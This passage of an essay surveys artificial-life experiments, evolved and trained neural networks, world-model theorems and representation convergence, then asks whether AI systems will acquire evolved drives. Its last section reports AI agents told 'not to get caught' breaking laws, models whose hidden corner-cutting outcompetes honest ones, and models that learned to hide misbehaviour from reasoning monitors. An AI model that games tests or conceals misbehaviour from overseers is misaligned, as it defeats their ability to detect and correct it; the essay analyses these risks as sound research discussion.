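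Yaeger, Virgil Griffith and Olaf Sporns later measured how complex the activity in these networks became. For comparison, they ran a second world in which births and deaths happened at the same moments as in the first, but chance decided which creatures reproduced or died. Complexity rose faster at first in the world with natural selection, then levelled off. In the random world it kept rising and eventually became higher.

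This is one of the few direct tests of the fourth link, which says that the pressure continues after behaviour is already good enough. In Polyworld it didn't continue: selection drove complexity up while this helped the creatures survive, then kept it roughly constant. Complexity in the random world followed Gould's undirected walk away from a wall, so the more complex networks there were no sign of better behaviour. Scarce food and competition weren't enough to keep up the pressure, though a world with more ways to survive might have sustained it for longer.

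Social competition can drive intelligence further, at least in a model. In 2012 Luke McNally, Sam Brown and Andrew Jackson evolved small neural networks that played repeated games in which each player could cooperate or take advantage of the other. The payoffs, minus a penalty for network size, determined which networks reproduced. Selection still favoured larger networks, because they could respond better to a partner's previous moves. Their cleverer strategies then made larger size an advantage for other networks too.

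That result shows that the social arms race can work as its supporters say, but not how often it does. The networks only played games with partners, so they couldn't succeed in other ways, such as by digesting twigs or laying more eggs. They were also tiny, and they evolved better strategies for two simple games, which is far from general problem-solving. The weak link between social life and brain size in birds suggests that other pressures often matter more outside the model.

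The best-known experiment on competition and tool use, now mainly of historical interest, is a 2019 OpenAI simulation in which agents played hide-and-seek. Hiders scored points when no seeker could see them, and seekers scored when they could see a hider. The scarce resources were boxes, ramps and the short time before the seekers could move. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over with ramps. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could move. The seekers next learned to stand on a box and ride it across the floor, and the hiders began locking the boxes as well.

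Competition did produce the tool use, since nobody had rewarded the agents for it. But the designers chose the goal, the objects and the agents' ability to move and lock them. They also chose the learning method, reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to earn more points and involves no population of inherited variants. An arms race needs possible countermoves, so this one ended once the hiders had locked everything the seekers could use.

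### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida started with a self-copying program written by a person. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, asked whether copying could begin without such a program. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. In their main language, only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round, the computer joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program, and cut it in half. Some instructions copied a byte from one place to another, so running a pair could change either half.

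There was no goal and no score. The scarce resource was space, because the number of programs never changed and a program could copy itself only by overwriting another one. If $S$ is a self-copier and $F$ is the program it overwrites, its "food", then

$$S + F \rightarrow 2S.$$

To detect a takeover, the researchers measured what they call high-order entropy:

$$C = H - \frac{K}{n}$$

Here $H$ measures the variety of single bytes in the soup, and $K/n$ is the compressed size of the whole soup per byte. For random bytes, both are about 8 bits, and $C$ is close to zero. If the soup consists of copies of one program with 64 different bytes, $H$ is 6 bits, but the soup compresses to almost nothing, so $C$ is close to 6. A sudden rise in $C$ therefore shows that something has been copying itself.

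Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation, so it wasn't necessary. Most of the self-copiers also weren't there from the beginning. When the researchers planted a working self-copier, it took over within 128 rounds in 22% of runs, but without one planted, only 3 runs in 1,000 had a takeover that early. They concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

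Whether self-copiers arose depended greatly on the programming language. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself into the program next to it. About 512 of 131,072 random programs would begin with that byte, and self-copiers took over within 1,000 rounds in nearly every run. In a language called SUBLEQ, the researchers saw no self-copiers arise even after running programs billions of times. The shortest self-copier they could write in it took 60 bytes, and a variant of the language reduced this only to 25. There are about $10^{60}$ strings of 25 bytes, so chance alone was unlikely to produce one that worked. When the researchers planted a self-copier, it often took over quickly, so selection could act in SUBLEQ once a self-copier existed.

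Ray warned in 1991 that the machine code of real computers might be too brittle to evolve much, because almost any change breaks a program. But when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues simulated the Z80, a real processor, self-copiers arose from random code and formed communities of several types. Later kinds with more robust copying instructions often replaced them. Programs therefore kept improving after the first self-copiers took over, but mostly at copying.

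Self-copying is not intelligence, because a program can replace whatever is next to it with itself without any information about its neighbour and without solving a problem for which it lacks a ready-made answer. These experiments concern the first link in the chain, copying with inherited variation. They show that this link can form in some simulated worlds without a designer writing the first copier, which is a substantial result, but they provide very little evidence about the other four links.

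A world that can carry out any computation may still be unable to support self-replication. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) proved this in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* by designing a simple grid world in which separate computing devices can run any program but stop as soon as they enter one another's territory. Because the devices cannot pass information on, nothing in that world can keep making working copies of itself.

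### A simpler explanation

In July 2026 some of the same Google researchers, including Agüera y Arcas, critiqued their earlier interpretation in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a paper named after the main language in the 2024 experiments. Instead of waiting for a takeover, the team tested directly for self-copying. They ran a program next to random bytes, ran the resulting copy next to new random bytes, and repeated this several times to see whether the program survived. This let them study how self-copiers first appear separately from how they spread.

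They then compared several ways of finding a self-copier:

| Where the programs came from | Average number tested before finding a self-copier |
|---|---|
| Completely random bytes | 29 million |
| Programs rewriting one another in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| As above, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

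The value 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart. By these counts, the last method is about 53 times as fast as the soup. The paper gives a factor of about 25, apparently from comparing the last figure with the soup's 2.5 million interactions, each of which changes two programs.

Programs that rewrite one another are about six times better than chance at finding self-copiers. But programs made from scratch, using random bytes in the soup's own proportions, do three times better than the soup. A good part of the soup's advantage may therefore come from useful instructions becoming more common, rather than from building complex programs out of simpler ones.

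Someone defending the 2024 interpretation could object that the fastest methods rely on people who knew which bytes were instructions. The objection is fair for the last two rows, since early chemistry had nobody to tune it. The number of bytes that change also matters. When Knierim and colleagues changed only one byte in 200 at a time and drew the new bytes at random, they had to test 950 million programs. With the best mix they had to test only 1.9 million, which is still fewer than the soup needed.

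The critique also bears on Agüera y Arcas's view that merging drives the growth of complexity. Knierim and colleagues cancelled any interaction that would have joined copied pieces of code into combinations beyond a set level of complexity. Self-copiers still appeared, a little more slowly under the strictest of the ordinary limits, but they no longer took over. The first self-copier therefore did not need to be built up by merging. The researchers still think that recombination, the mixing of genetic material, is powerful in biology, but they no longer regard their soup as a good model of it. The critique weakens the explanation that merging produced the self-copiers, but not the finding that random code can give rise to them.

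### Evolution with a language model choosing the mutations

Most random mutations break a program or do nothing. In some recent systems, a language model trained on large amounts of human writing and code proposes the changes instead. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, keeps a collection of programs, uses language models to revise promising ones, tests the results and keeps the best. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previously known method.

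The scarce resource here is a place in the collection, and the reward is a score defined by people, so the process resembles breeding more than natural selection. It stops being useful when the score can't be improved further or no longer reflects what people want. It is good evidence that variation and selection can find new solutions, but it can't show that they produce intelligence from nothing, because the source of the variation is already very capable.

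In January 2026, researchers at Sakana AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described Digital Red Queen, which evolves programs through an arms race in Core War, a game in which programs compete for control of a simulated computer. Ray had observed that Core War programs could copy themselves but not evolve. In the new system, a language model writes and modifies programs until one can beat the winners of earlier rounds. Over many rounds, the programs got better at beating human-written opponents they had not faced before, and programs from separate runs came to behave more alike.

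This looks like convergent evolution under competition, as the expected view predicts. But the same language model proposed the changes in every run, so some of the similarity may come from that model's tendencies. The programs also became better all-round fighters in only one game, and didn't need to improve at anything else.

*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (Zare, 2026) proposes a design without goals or human-written scores, in which simulated units compete for a limited supply of computational energy and must process data to get it. Zare predicts that analogical reasoning and something like curiosity will emerge, as the strong form of the claim implies. His prediction comes from a theoretical framework, not an experiment.

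### Can anyone set up the right world?

The computer scientist Risto Miikkulainen thinks that evolution on computers needs more realistic constraints. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a talk in which he named four: limited resources, bodies that evolve together with brains, arms races between competitors, and situations in which individuals have to coordinate. One of his examples was a simulation of hyenas that steal food from lions. A single hyena can't drive off a lion, and the simulation showed how coordinated attacks could plausibly evolve from individual risk-taking.

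In another example, researchers evolved characters for a video game. The characters soon played well, but they didn't play like people until the researchers limited their accuracy and reaction times. Evolving human-like intelligence may therefore require human-like limits, even though capable programs may evolve without them.

Tierra had two of the four constraints, limited resources and an arms race, and its programs became shorter. So a list of constraints can't fully specify what produces intelligence. The details also matter, such as whether longer programs get more processor time or whether food is hard enough to find that the benefits of learning outweigh its disadvantages. Miikkulainen's view is best taken as advice about which conditions to study.

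*An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2021) claims that no such search can succeed. Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligence evolved because every living thing has a drive to survive and reproduce, and because an immense series of mostly chance events followed from that drive. They say that nobody knows how to engineer the drive, or understands evolutionary pressure well enough to reproduce it outside highly artificial conditions. They also argue that evolution is more complex than the intelligent life it produced, so anyone who could emulate it would not need to evolve intelligence because they could build it directly.

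The experiments with random code are good evidence against the first point. Nobody gave those programs a drive to reproduce. Programs that happened to copy themselves became common, and the population then seemed full of programs trying to reproduce. Lewontin's conditions for selection don't include such a drive.

The argument from complexity rests on confusing describing a process with starting it. The starting conditions can be much simpler than what comes out of them. Parasites evolved in Ray's program even though he had no model of them. Someone might likewise set up a world in which intelligence evolves, without being able to predict or explain how.

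Landgrebe and Smith also argue more generally that the real world keeps changing in ways no fixed set of variables can capture, so data from it can never be representative enough to train a machine. They conclude that a machine able to converse spontaneously at length, as people do, is "unreachable", and they give traffic in downtown San Francisco as an example of a situation self-driving cars can't handle. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and driverless taxis carry passengers in San Francisco. These systems still make mistakes, and none of them evolved spontaneously, so they don't directly refute the claim about evolution, but they make the general argument behind it hard to trust.

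Nobody knows which conditions would lead intelligence to evolve in a computer, and no experiment has come close to producing human-level intelligence by natural selection alone. That failure is weak evidence that it can't happen. According to *Artificial Life and Natural Intelligence* (Downing, 2004), artificial life researchers have traditionally avoided high-level intelligence, partly because they had seen AI researchers promise too much. The experiments were also tiny compared with the simulation that Shulman and Bostrom thought evolving intelligence might need. We therefore can't infer much about evolution on a planet from the failure of a few thousand simulated creatures to become intelligent.

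### Evolution that doesn't run out

Evolution is open-ended if it keeps producing new kinds of adaptation. The claim that intelligence is inevitable depends on something like this, because a process that stops producing them early may get no further than simple learning. Ray counted a system as alive only if it was capable of open-ended evolution, and he believed that Tierra was. His test was whether the system evolved structures or processes that its creator had not designed or foreseen, and Tierra's parasites pass it. A stricter test is whether new adaptations still appear after a very long time, and Tierra is much less impressive on that test. A finite run can show that evolution has slowed down, but it can't prove that evolution will never stop.

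Evolution on computers usually stalls because further changes bring no advantage. Avida rewarded nine functions, so a program that performed all nine could earn no more rewards. In Polyworld, a moderately complex brain was enough to survive and reproduce. A shortage of possible programs is a lesser obstacle, since there are about $10^{154}$ programs of 64 bytes, far more than any computer could try.

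Living things avoid this problem partly through the feedback that Gershenson describes, in which each organism is part of the others' environment. A simulation can work the same way only if its creatures can change their world and create opportunities for one another. They probably also need to be able to combine into larger units, as cells once combined into bodies. Stephanie Forrest, another speaker at Miikkulainen's workshop, included these features in a list of what computer evolution should borrow from biology. Millhouse and colleagues report that her list included open-endedness, major transitions and the joint evolution of different species.

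The first experiments of this kind showed the need for variety. In 1953 the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli used an early computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to evolve patterns of numbers in a row of 512 cells. Each number copied itself into other cells, and a rule determined what happened when two collided. Combinations of numbers appeared that copied themselves as a group, repaired damage or lived as parasites. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) describe his results and repeat some of the experiments in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*.

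Evolution didn't remain open-ended when the same rule applied everywhere, but it kept going for longer when different rules applied in different parts of the row. Space was scarce in both cases, so the difference came from the variation in rules. Barricelli later had competing patterns play a simple game for the right to reproduce, and their strategies improved over the generations. Even in these early experiments, selection improved the use of information when reproduction depended on it.

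Whether any system has shown open-ended evolution depends on the test. In the 1990s the philosopher Mark Bedau and his colleagues proposed statistical measures of whether a system keeps producing new components that last because they are useful. Alastair Channon later reported that his simulated world, Geb, passed. Its creatures had evolving neural networks and competed for space, but their behaviour consisted of things like following and fighting. No computer system has yet shown open-ended evolution in the ordinary sense, which suggests something like the history of life.

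Geb's result also illustrates that a world can keep producing useful novelties without producing much intelligence, just as most lineages on Earth have kept adapting for hundreds of millions of years without learning to use tools. Open-ended evolution would give intelligence more time to appear, but selection would still have to favour it over everything else a creature could evolve.

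## Whether AI systems will think as evolved minds do

Engineers train most AI systems instead of evolving them, but training might still lead to minds like ours. There seem to be only a few good designs for an eye. If there are also only a few good ways to solve problems, AI systems and animals may end up using the same ones.

An AI system could think like an evolved mind because it does the same task, works under the same limits, or was trained on human data. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both swim fast, whereas a toy dolphin has that shape because someone copied a dolphin. A language model that seems to think like a person could do so because it faces similar tasks and limits, or because it learned to copy people. If the likeness comes only from human data, we can learn little from it about other capable minds.

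### Why a capable agent has to know its world

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an intelligent machine can do without an internal model of the world because it can always consult the world itself. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent with a wide enough range of goals can't do without one. The term "world model" has several meanings, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists learned simulators and video generators among them. In the theorem, it means an estimate of the probability that each action, taken in each state, will lead to each possible next state.

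The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can eventually reach any state from any other and the rules never change. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions and doesn't choose at random. Each goal is a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either make a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The number of steps is the goal's depth.

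Suppose that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at most a fraction $\delta$ below the best possible. Its choices alone are then enough to work out each probability, with an error of no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If an action works half the time and $\delta$ is 10%, an agent that can handle goals of 101 steps must have information that determines this probability to within about 0.075. For goals of 10,001 steps, the margin shrinks to 0.0075.

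The proof works by offering the agent bets. Imagine a robot and a door that opens on some fraction of pushes. The robot wins if it presses a red button and the door then opens at most $k$ times in 100 pushes, or if it presses a blue button and the door then opens more than $k$ times. It can't affect how often the door opens, so its only decision is which button to press. If it presses blue for every $k$ up to 69 and red from 70 onwards, its choices imply that the door opens on about 70% of pushes. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole model without anyone looking inside the robot.

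An agent that pursues only immediate results is exempt because it only has to pick the action most likely to work at once. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices needn't contain any information about how likely that action is to work. Agents that plan further ahead can still know little about rare events. If an action has some result once in 1,000 tries, the permitted error for the 101-step agent is nearly five times that probability.

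Real agents rarely meet the theorem's standard for every goal, so Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered fairly accurate models, which improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their world and to agents that choose partly at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half. It also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough.

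The theorem applies equally to a trained network, an evolved animal and a handwritten program, because it doesn't depend on how the agent arose. Richens and colleagues suggest that it could therefore replace theories that trace advanced mental abilities to particular pressures, such as uncertain food or complicated societies. I think that goes too far. The theorem specifies what an agent must contain if it can reach many long-range goals, but it doesn't explain why a lineage would become such an agent. A cactus bee survives with a short inherited program, and its descendants would evolve the brain needed for long-range goals only if they gained more from those goals than they lost by growing it.

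The theorem also doesn't specify the form of the model. Two agents could store the same information about their world in different ways, just as a table and a formula can give the same tide predictions. Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent needn't use its model for planning. The theorem therefore predicts part of what a capable mind knows but very little about how it thinks.

### Short lives, small brains and narrow communication

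*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces much of how people think to three limits that machines can often avoid.

| Human limit | What it leads to | How machines can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn | Learning from few examples | Train on far more data |
| Computation in one brain | Breaking problems into parts | Add more processors |
| Communication between brains | Language, teaching and cumulative culture | Copy what one system has learned into another |

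People have less than a million hours in which to learn. Someone who spent all of them listening to speech at 150 words a minute would hear fewer than 9 billion words. The language model GPT-3, from 2020, trained on more than 400 billion words and word fragments, which would take over 5,000 years to say aloud at that rate. People can't collect that much experience, so they need strong built-in expectations about the world. Griffiths compares evolution to a long period of training that supplies those expectations before birth.

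The second limit, on computation, makes it important to decide how much to think. Griffiths describes this as choosing the computation $c$ that gives the largest value of

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}_c[u(a)] - \text{cost}(c),$$

where the first term is how good the best action $a$ looks after the computation. Suppose that one minute of thought leads to a choice worth 70 on average and ten minutes lead to one worth 80. If each minute costs 2, stopping after one minute is better, by 68 to 60. For a machine that can do the same thinking at a cost of 0.1 a minute, ten minutes are better, by 79 to 69.9. The same rule produces a quick guess in one case and a long calculation in the other.

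Rubik's cube shows how different the results can be. Computers have established that no position is more than 20 moves from the solution, and they can look up the shortest route in a very large table. The fastest people use about 50 moves, but their methods fit in a booklet and have subgoals, such as finishing one side first. Subgoals are useful when a solver can't compute enough to plan all the way to the end. Griffiths thinks this is why Go programs' moves can seem alien to experts, who look for a subgoal behind each move and find none.

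Griffiths concludes that machines without human limits could be intelligent in a different way. Wang, who builds such limits into his definition of intelligence, would hesitate to call them intelligent. Griffiths's argument explains the features of human thought better than its origins. All vertebrates have short lives, finite brains and no way to copy memories, as he acknowledges, but few have anything like cumulative culture. The limits seem to shape the solution only once a species is already tackling problems too large for one brain.

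The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell would be more hesitant to treat these features as peculiarly human. Millhouse and colleagues summarise a talk in which she called it a fallacy to think that intelligence has a pure form, separate from any agent's limits and goals. Curiosity and imitation, for example, might be quirks of our species, or every general intelligence might need them to some degree.

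Machines can also face all three limits at once. Griffiths's example is a space probe that has to act on its own, save power and communicate over a slow link. By his reasoning, such a probe should think more like us than a program in a data centre does. Programs in data centres also have limits, including running costs and the amount of text a language model can take in at once, but their owners can often relax these by adding hardware, which can't be done with a brain.

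### Networks that pay for their wiring

An experiment on artificial networks tested what one physical limit does. A brain has to fit inside a skull, and long nerve fibres take energy to grow and maintain. Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*, gave the units of a neural network positions in three-dimensional space and trained the network on a simple inference task. In simplified form, training reduced the sum

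$$\text{errors on the task} + \gamma \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|\, d_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between units $i$ and $j$, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and $\gamma$ sets the price of wiring. A connection between distant units therefore had to reduce errors more than one between neighbours to be worth keeping.

The networks developed several features of primate brains. Units with similar functions ended up near one another, in tightly connected clusters with a few links between clusters. Many units also responded to combinations of information rather than just one thing, which saves energy. These features appeared together, though the researchers hadn't specified any of them.

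That is good evidence that a shared limit can produce a shared structure, but it doesn't show that brain-like wiring makes a network more capable. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, in which researchers imposed clustered wiring on networks that had no penalty for long connections, and performance didn't change. Clusters and shortcuts are a good way to save wire, so they don't help when long connections carry no penalty.

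Networks seem to need more of the brain's physical conditions to resemble it more closely. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, networks predicted measured human brain activity only when their units had positions in space, and the prediction depended on arranging the regions as they are in a real brain. Most networks in data centres have no such positions, and linking any two of their units takes about the same resources, so we shouldn't expect them to develop a brain's layout, however capable they become.

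### Whether models converge on one picture of the world

AI systems might resemble one another, and perhaps us, in which things they treat as similar. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and inputs that it treats as similar get similar lists. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data, with different goals, are converging on the same representation because all their data come from the same world. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and the hypothesis is that a network that learns well enough from either will come to represent the world that produced them.

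To compare two models, Huh and colleagues gave a language model 1,024 captions from Wikipedia and a vision model the matching pictures. They then found each item's $k$ nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many the two lists had in common:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the neighbours of item $i$ in the two models, and $n$ is the number of items. If three of the ten captions nearest to "a red fox in snow" belong to pictures among the ten nearest to the fox's picture, that item scores 0.3. Models that agreed completely would score 1.

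Better language models had representations more like those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more like one another. Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect this: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. But the highest agreement score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, so the two shared fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

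Part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some measures give higher scores to models that represent each input with a longer list of numbers, even when the models have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models offer 144 chances of a lucky match, while two 40-layer models offer 1,600. Both effects can make larger models look more alike just because they are larger.

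To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues paired each picture with a random caption and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. They concluded that models are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

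*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the nearest-neighbour result shows only rough agreement. Among 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. Among millions, a vision model's closest match might be a car at the same angle, while a language model's might be a car of the same make at any angle. When the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score for ten neighbours between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection doesn't fully explain the fall.

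A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance would produce in a collection this large, so the agreement is real but coarse. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement stayed stable at every collection size. The models separate cars from birds in broadly the same way, but they arrange the cars differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100 to 250 words. Among recent language models, better reasoning scores no longer came with greater similarity to vision models, although the earlier trend partly continued on some of the tests from 2024.

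Koepke and colleagues compare this with the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world, such as a tick's world of warmth or a bat's world of echoes. These worlds can partly overlap.

Similar representations needn't lead to similar reasoning either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. The models represented their inputs in similar ways but reasoned differently. Their similarity score was 0.864 before training and 0.612 afterwards, so some of the similarity must have come from their common design and not from anything they learned about the world. Both scores may be too high, because Gröger and colleagues found that this kind of measure gives inflated results.

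A similarity score also cannot show what a representation is about, according to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026). If most photographs of cows show them on grass, two models could group the pictures identically while both detect the grass rather than the cows. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that similarity depends partly on the data used to measure it, and that researchers do not agree on what the models are supposed to be converging towards.

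It is also hard to tell from these tests whether models agree because of the world itself or because of how people photographed and captioned it. Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping internet data would lead us to expect the coarse agreement they found. Huh and colleagues have one result that points beyond language. A map of colours based on which ones appear together in photographs is much like the map that language models learn from text, and both resemble human colour perception. But people took those photographs, with cameras designed to suit human eyes. A stronger test would use models trained on data that people neither selected nor described, from sensors unlike our own.

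### An uneven set of abilities

Machines often do badly at tasks that people find easy, which suggests that competence alone doesn't lead to minds like ours. Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Marvin Minsky, another pioneer of AI, suggested that we misjudge such tasks because we notice only the thinking that takes effort. Unlike algebra, walking across a room relies on abilities that evolution has refined for hundreds of millions of years.

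Programs had beaten human grandmasters at several difficult games by 2021, but they still struggled with many tasks that are little more than common sense to people and other animals. Millhouse and colleagues wrote that year that this contrast was surprisingly resilient, even though machines had become considerably better at seeing and moving.

AI has improved a great deal since 2021, so those weaknesses may have shrunk or disappeared. But the order in which machines gained their abilities is still evidence. Computers played excellent chess before they could move around a cluttered room, whereas animals had been moving around for hundreds of millions of years before humans played chess.

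Evolved minds, like AI models, have uneven abilities. Reed warblers, for example, detect cuckoos' eggs but not cuckoos' chicks. An animal's abilities reflect what helped its ancestors to breed, while a model's reflect its data and training goals, so we should expect their gaps to be in different places.

These gaps make it risky to infer a machine's other abilities from the ones it shares with us. *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence* (Dolgikh, 2024) argues that for this reason nobody should grade AI on a human scale. Its example, a scrambled logic question that a GPT model failed, comes from a few quick trials and is weak evidence about current systems. The general warning is more convincing, because a person who plays chess like a grandmaster can almost certainly cope with everyday situations too, but we have to test whether a machine that plays as well can do so.

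### What competence alone predicts

An agent that can achieve many long-range goals must have information about the consequences of its actions, and the more distant the goals, the more accurate that information must be. We can expect this of any such agent, even one that did not evolve and has never seen human language.

Richens and colleagues cite an earlier theorem, by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must also have learned what causes what. In a stable world, an agent can plan for rain by knowing that a falling barometer precedes it. If someone breaks the barometer, the agent also has to know that the barometer doesn't cause rain. So a mind that stays competent in many different conditions should have some grasp of causes, however it stores that knowledge.

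Competence doesn't predict subgoals, teaching, language or learning from few examples as strongly, because a machine with enough data, computation and ways to copy itself may succeed without them. It doesn't predict clustered wiring either. Coarse categories such as "car" and "bird" are useful for many tasks, which is a reason to expect them in any mind that deals with the same objects, but so far the evidence comes mostly from models that learned from human records.

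Researchers could test this by training agents from scratch in a simulated world, with unfamiliar senses and no human data. If the agents became good at long-range goals, the method of Richens and colleagues should recover an accurate model of that world from each of them. Their categories and ways of planning might still differ greatly. Their goals might too, because the theorem applies to agents that can pursue whichever goal they are given and does not predict which goals they would pursue on their own.

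## Whether AI systems will want what evolved creatures want

Animals generally avoid death, compete for food and mates, and cooperate when it helps them or their relatives. If such drives come with intelligence, capable AI systems should have them too. The argument that competition leads to intelligence doesn't show this, because it assumes the drives already exist, since creatures compete only if they need something. Drives can clearly exist without much intelligence, as a bacterium with no brain still grows, divides and swims towards food. It is harder to say whether a highly intelligent system could lack them.

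An AI system counts as wanting something here if it steers towards it in many different situations and finds another route when something blocks the first one, whether or not it feels anything.

### Intelligence without a survival instinct

In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people who fear a machine takeover confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. In their view, intelligence helps a system reach goals but doesn't supply them. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which built a survival instinct into even the simplest nervous systems. AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

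Zador and LeCun support this with other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females don't seek dominance. The elephants are good evidence that an intelligent animal needn't seek power over others, but not that intelligence can exist without self-preservation, because both sexes avoid death.

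In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry distinguishes two meanings of "goal". He argues that evolved creatures have drives they can't give up, tied to a sense of self, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on context. A language model, for example, stays idle forever if nobody prompts it. Boudry thinks many AI experts project the psychology of evolved creatures onto machines, and he cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who considers "superintelligence" an incoherent term. Boudry's description of digital systems fits a chatbot better than an agent that works unattended for hours on a single instruction.

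Even if AI systems never evolved, they could still acquire drives like those of evolved creatures. The main possible sources are selection among the AI systems themselves, goals that make survival useful, and imitation of people.

### Selection among AI systems

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for selection. In a loose sense they already do, but each condition works differently than it does in a wild population:

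| Condition | How AI development meets it | Difference from a wild population |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Developers build many models and adapt them to different uses | Engineers choose many of the changes for a reason |
| Inheritance | New models reuse the designs, data and code of older ones | Ideas also pass between rival companies, so lineages tangle |
| Differences in copying | Companies run more copies of models that customers prefer | People decide which models to copy |

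Training a neural network is mostly not selection of this kind, because it adjusts a single network. But developers use selection elsewhere. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry mentions repeated rounds of variation and selection applied to the instructions that guide a model, and to whole models.

Hendrycks expects selection to favour "selfish" systems, those that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it may earn more, and other companies may copy it. Lawless agents could become common this way even if nobody wants them. Hendrycks adds that AI generations could pass very quickly, and that strong global coordination could weaken the competition.

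Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's conditions don't specify who does the selecting, and that the result depends on this. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, often by killing the aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, yet it produced the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich treat control of reproduction as the test of domestication. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates, but AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release.

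Domesticated doesn't mean safe. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Breeders can also select only for what they are able to see. Suppose that one model in 100 has a hidden habit of cutting corners, which improves its test scores and gives it 5% more copies in each generation than an honest model gets. If nobody notices, the corner-cutters will outnumber the honest models after 95 generations. If testers catch and delete a share $d$ of them in each generation, the ratio of corner-cutters to honest models changes each time by a factor of

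$$1.05 \times (1 - d).$$

The habit dies out if testers catch more than about 4.8% of the corner-cutters. If cutting corners gave 50% more copies, testers would have to catch more than a third. So human choice works like dog breeding unless cheating is hard to spot and yields many extra copies, in which case human choice favours concealment.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers penalised models whenever their written reasoning showed misbehaviour. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

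### Breeders and ecosystems

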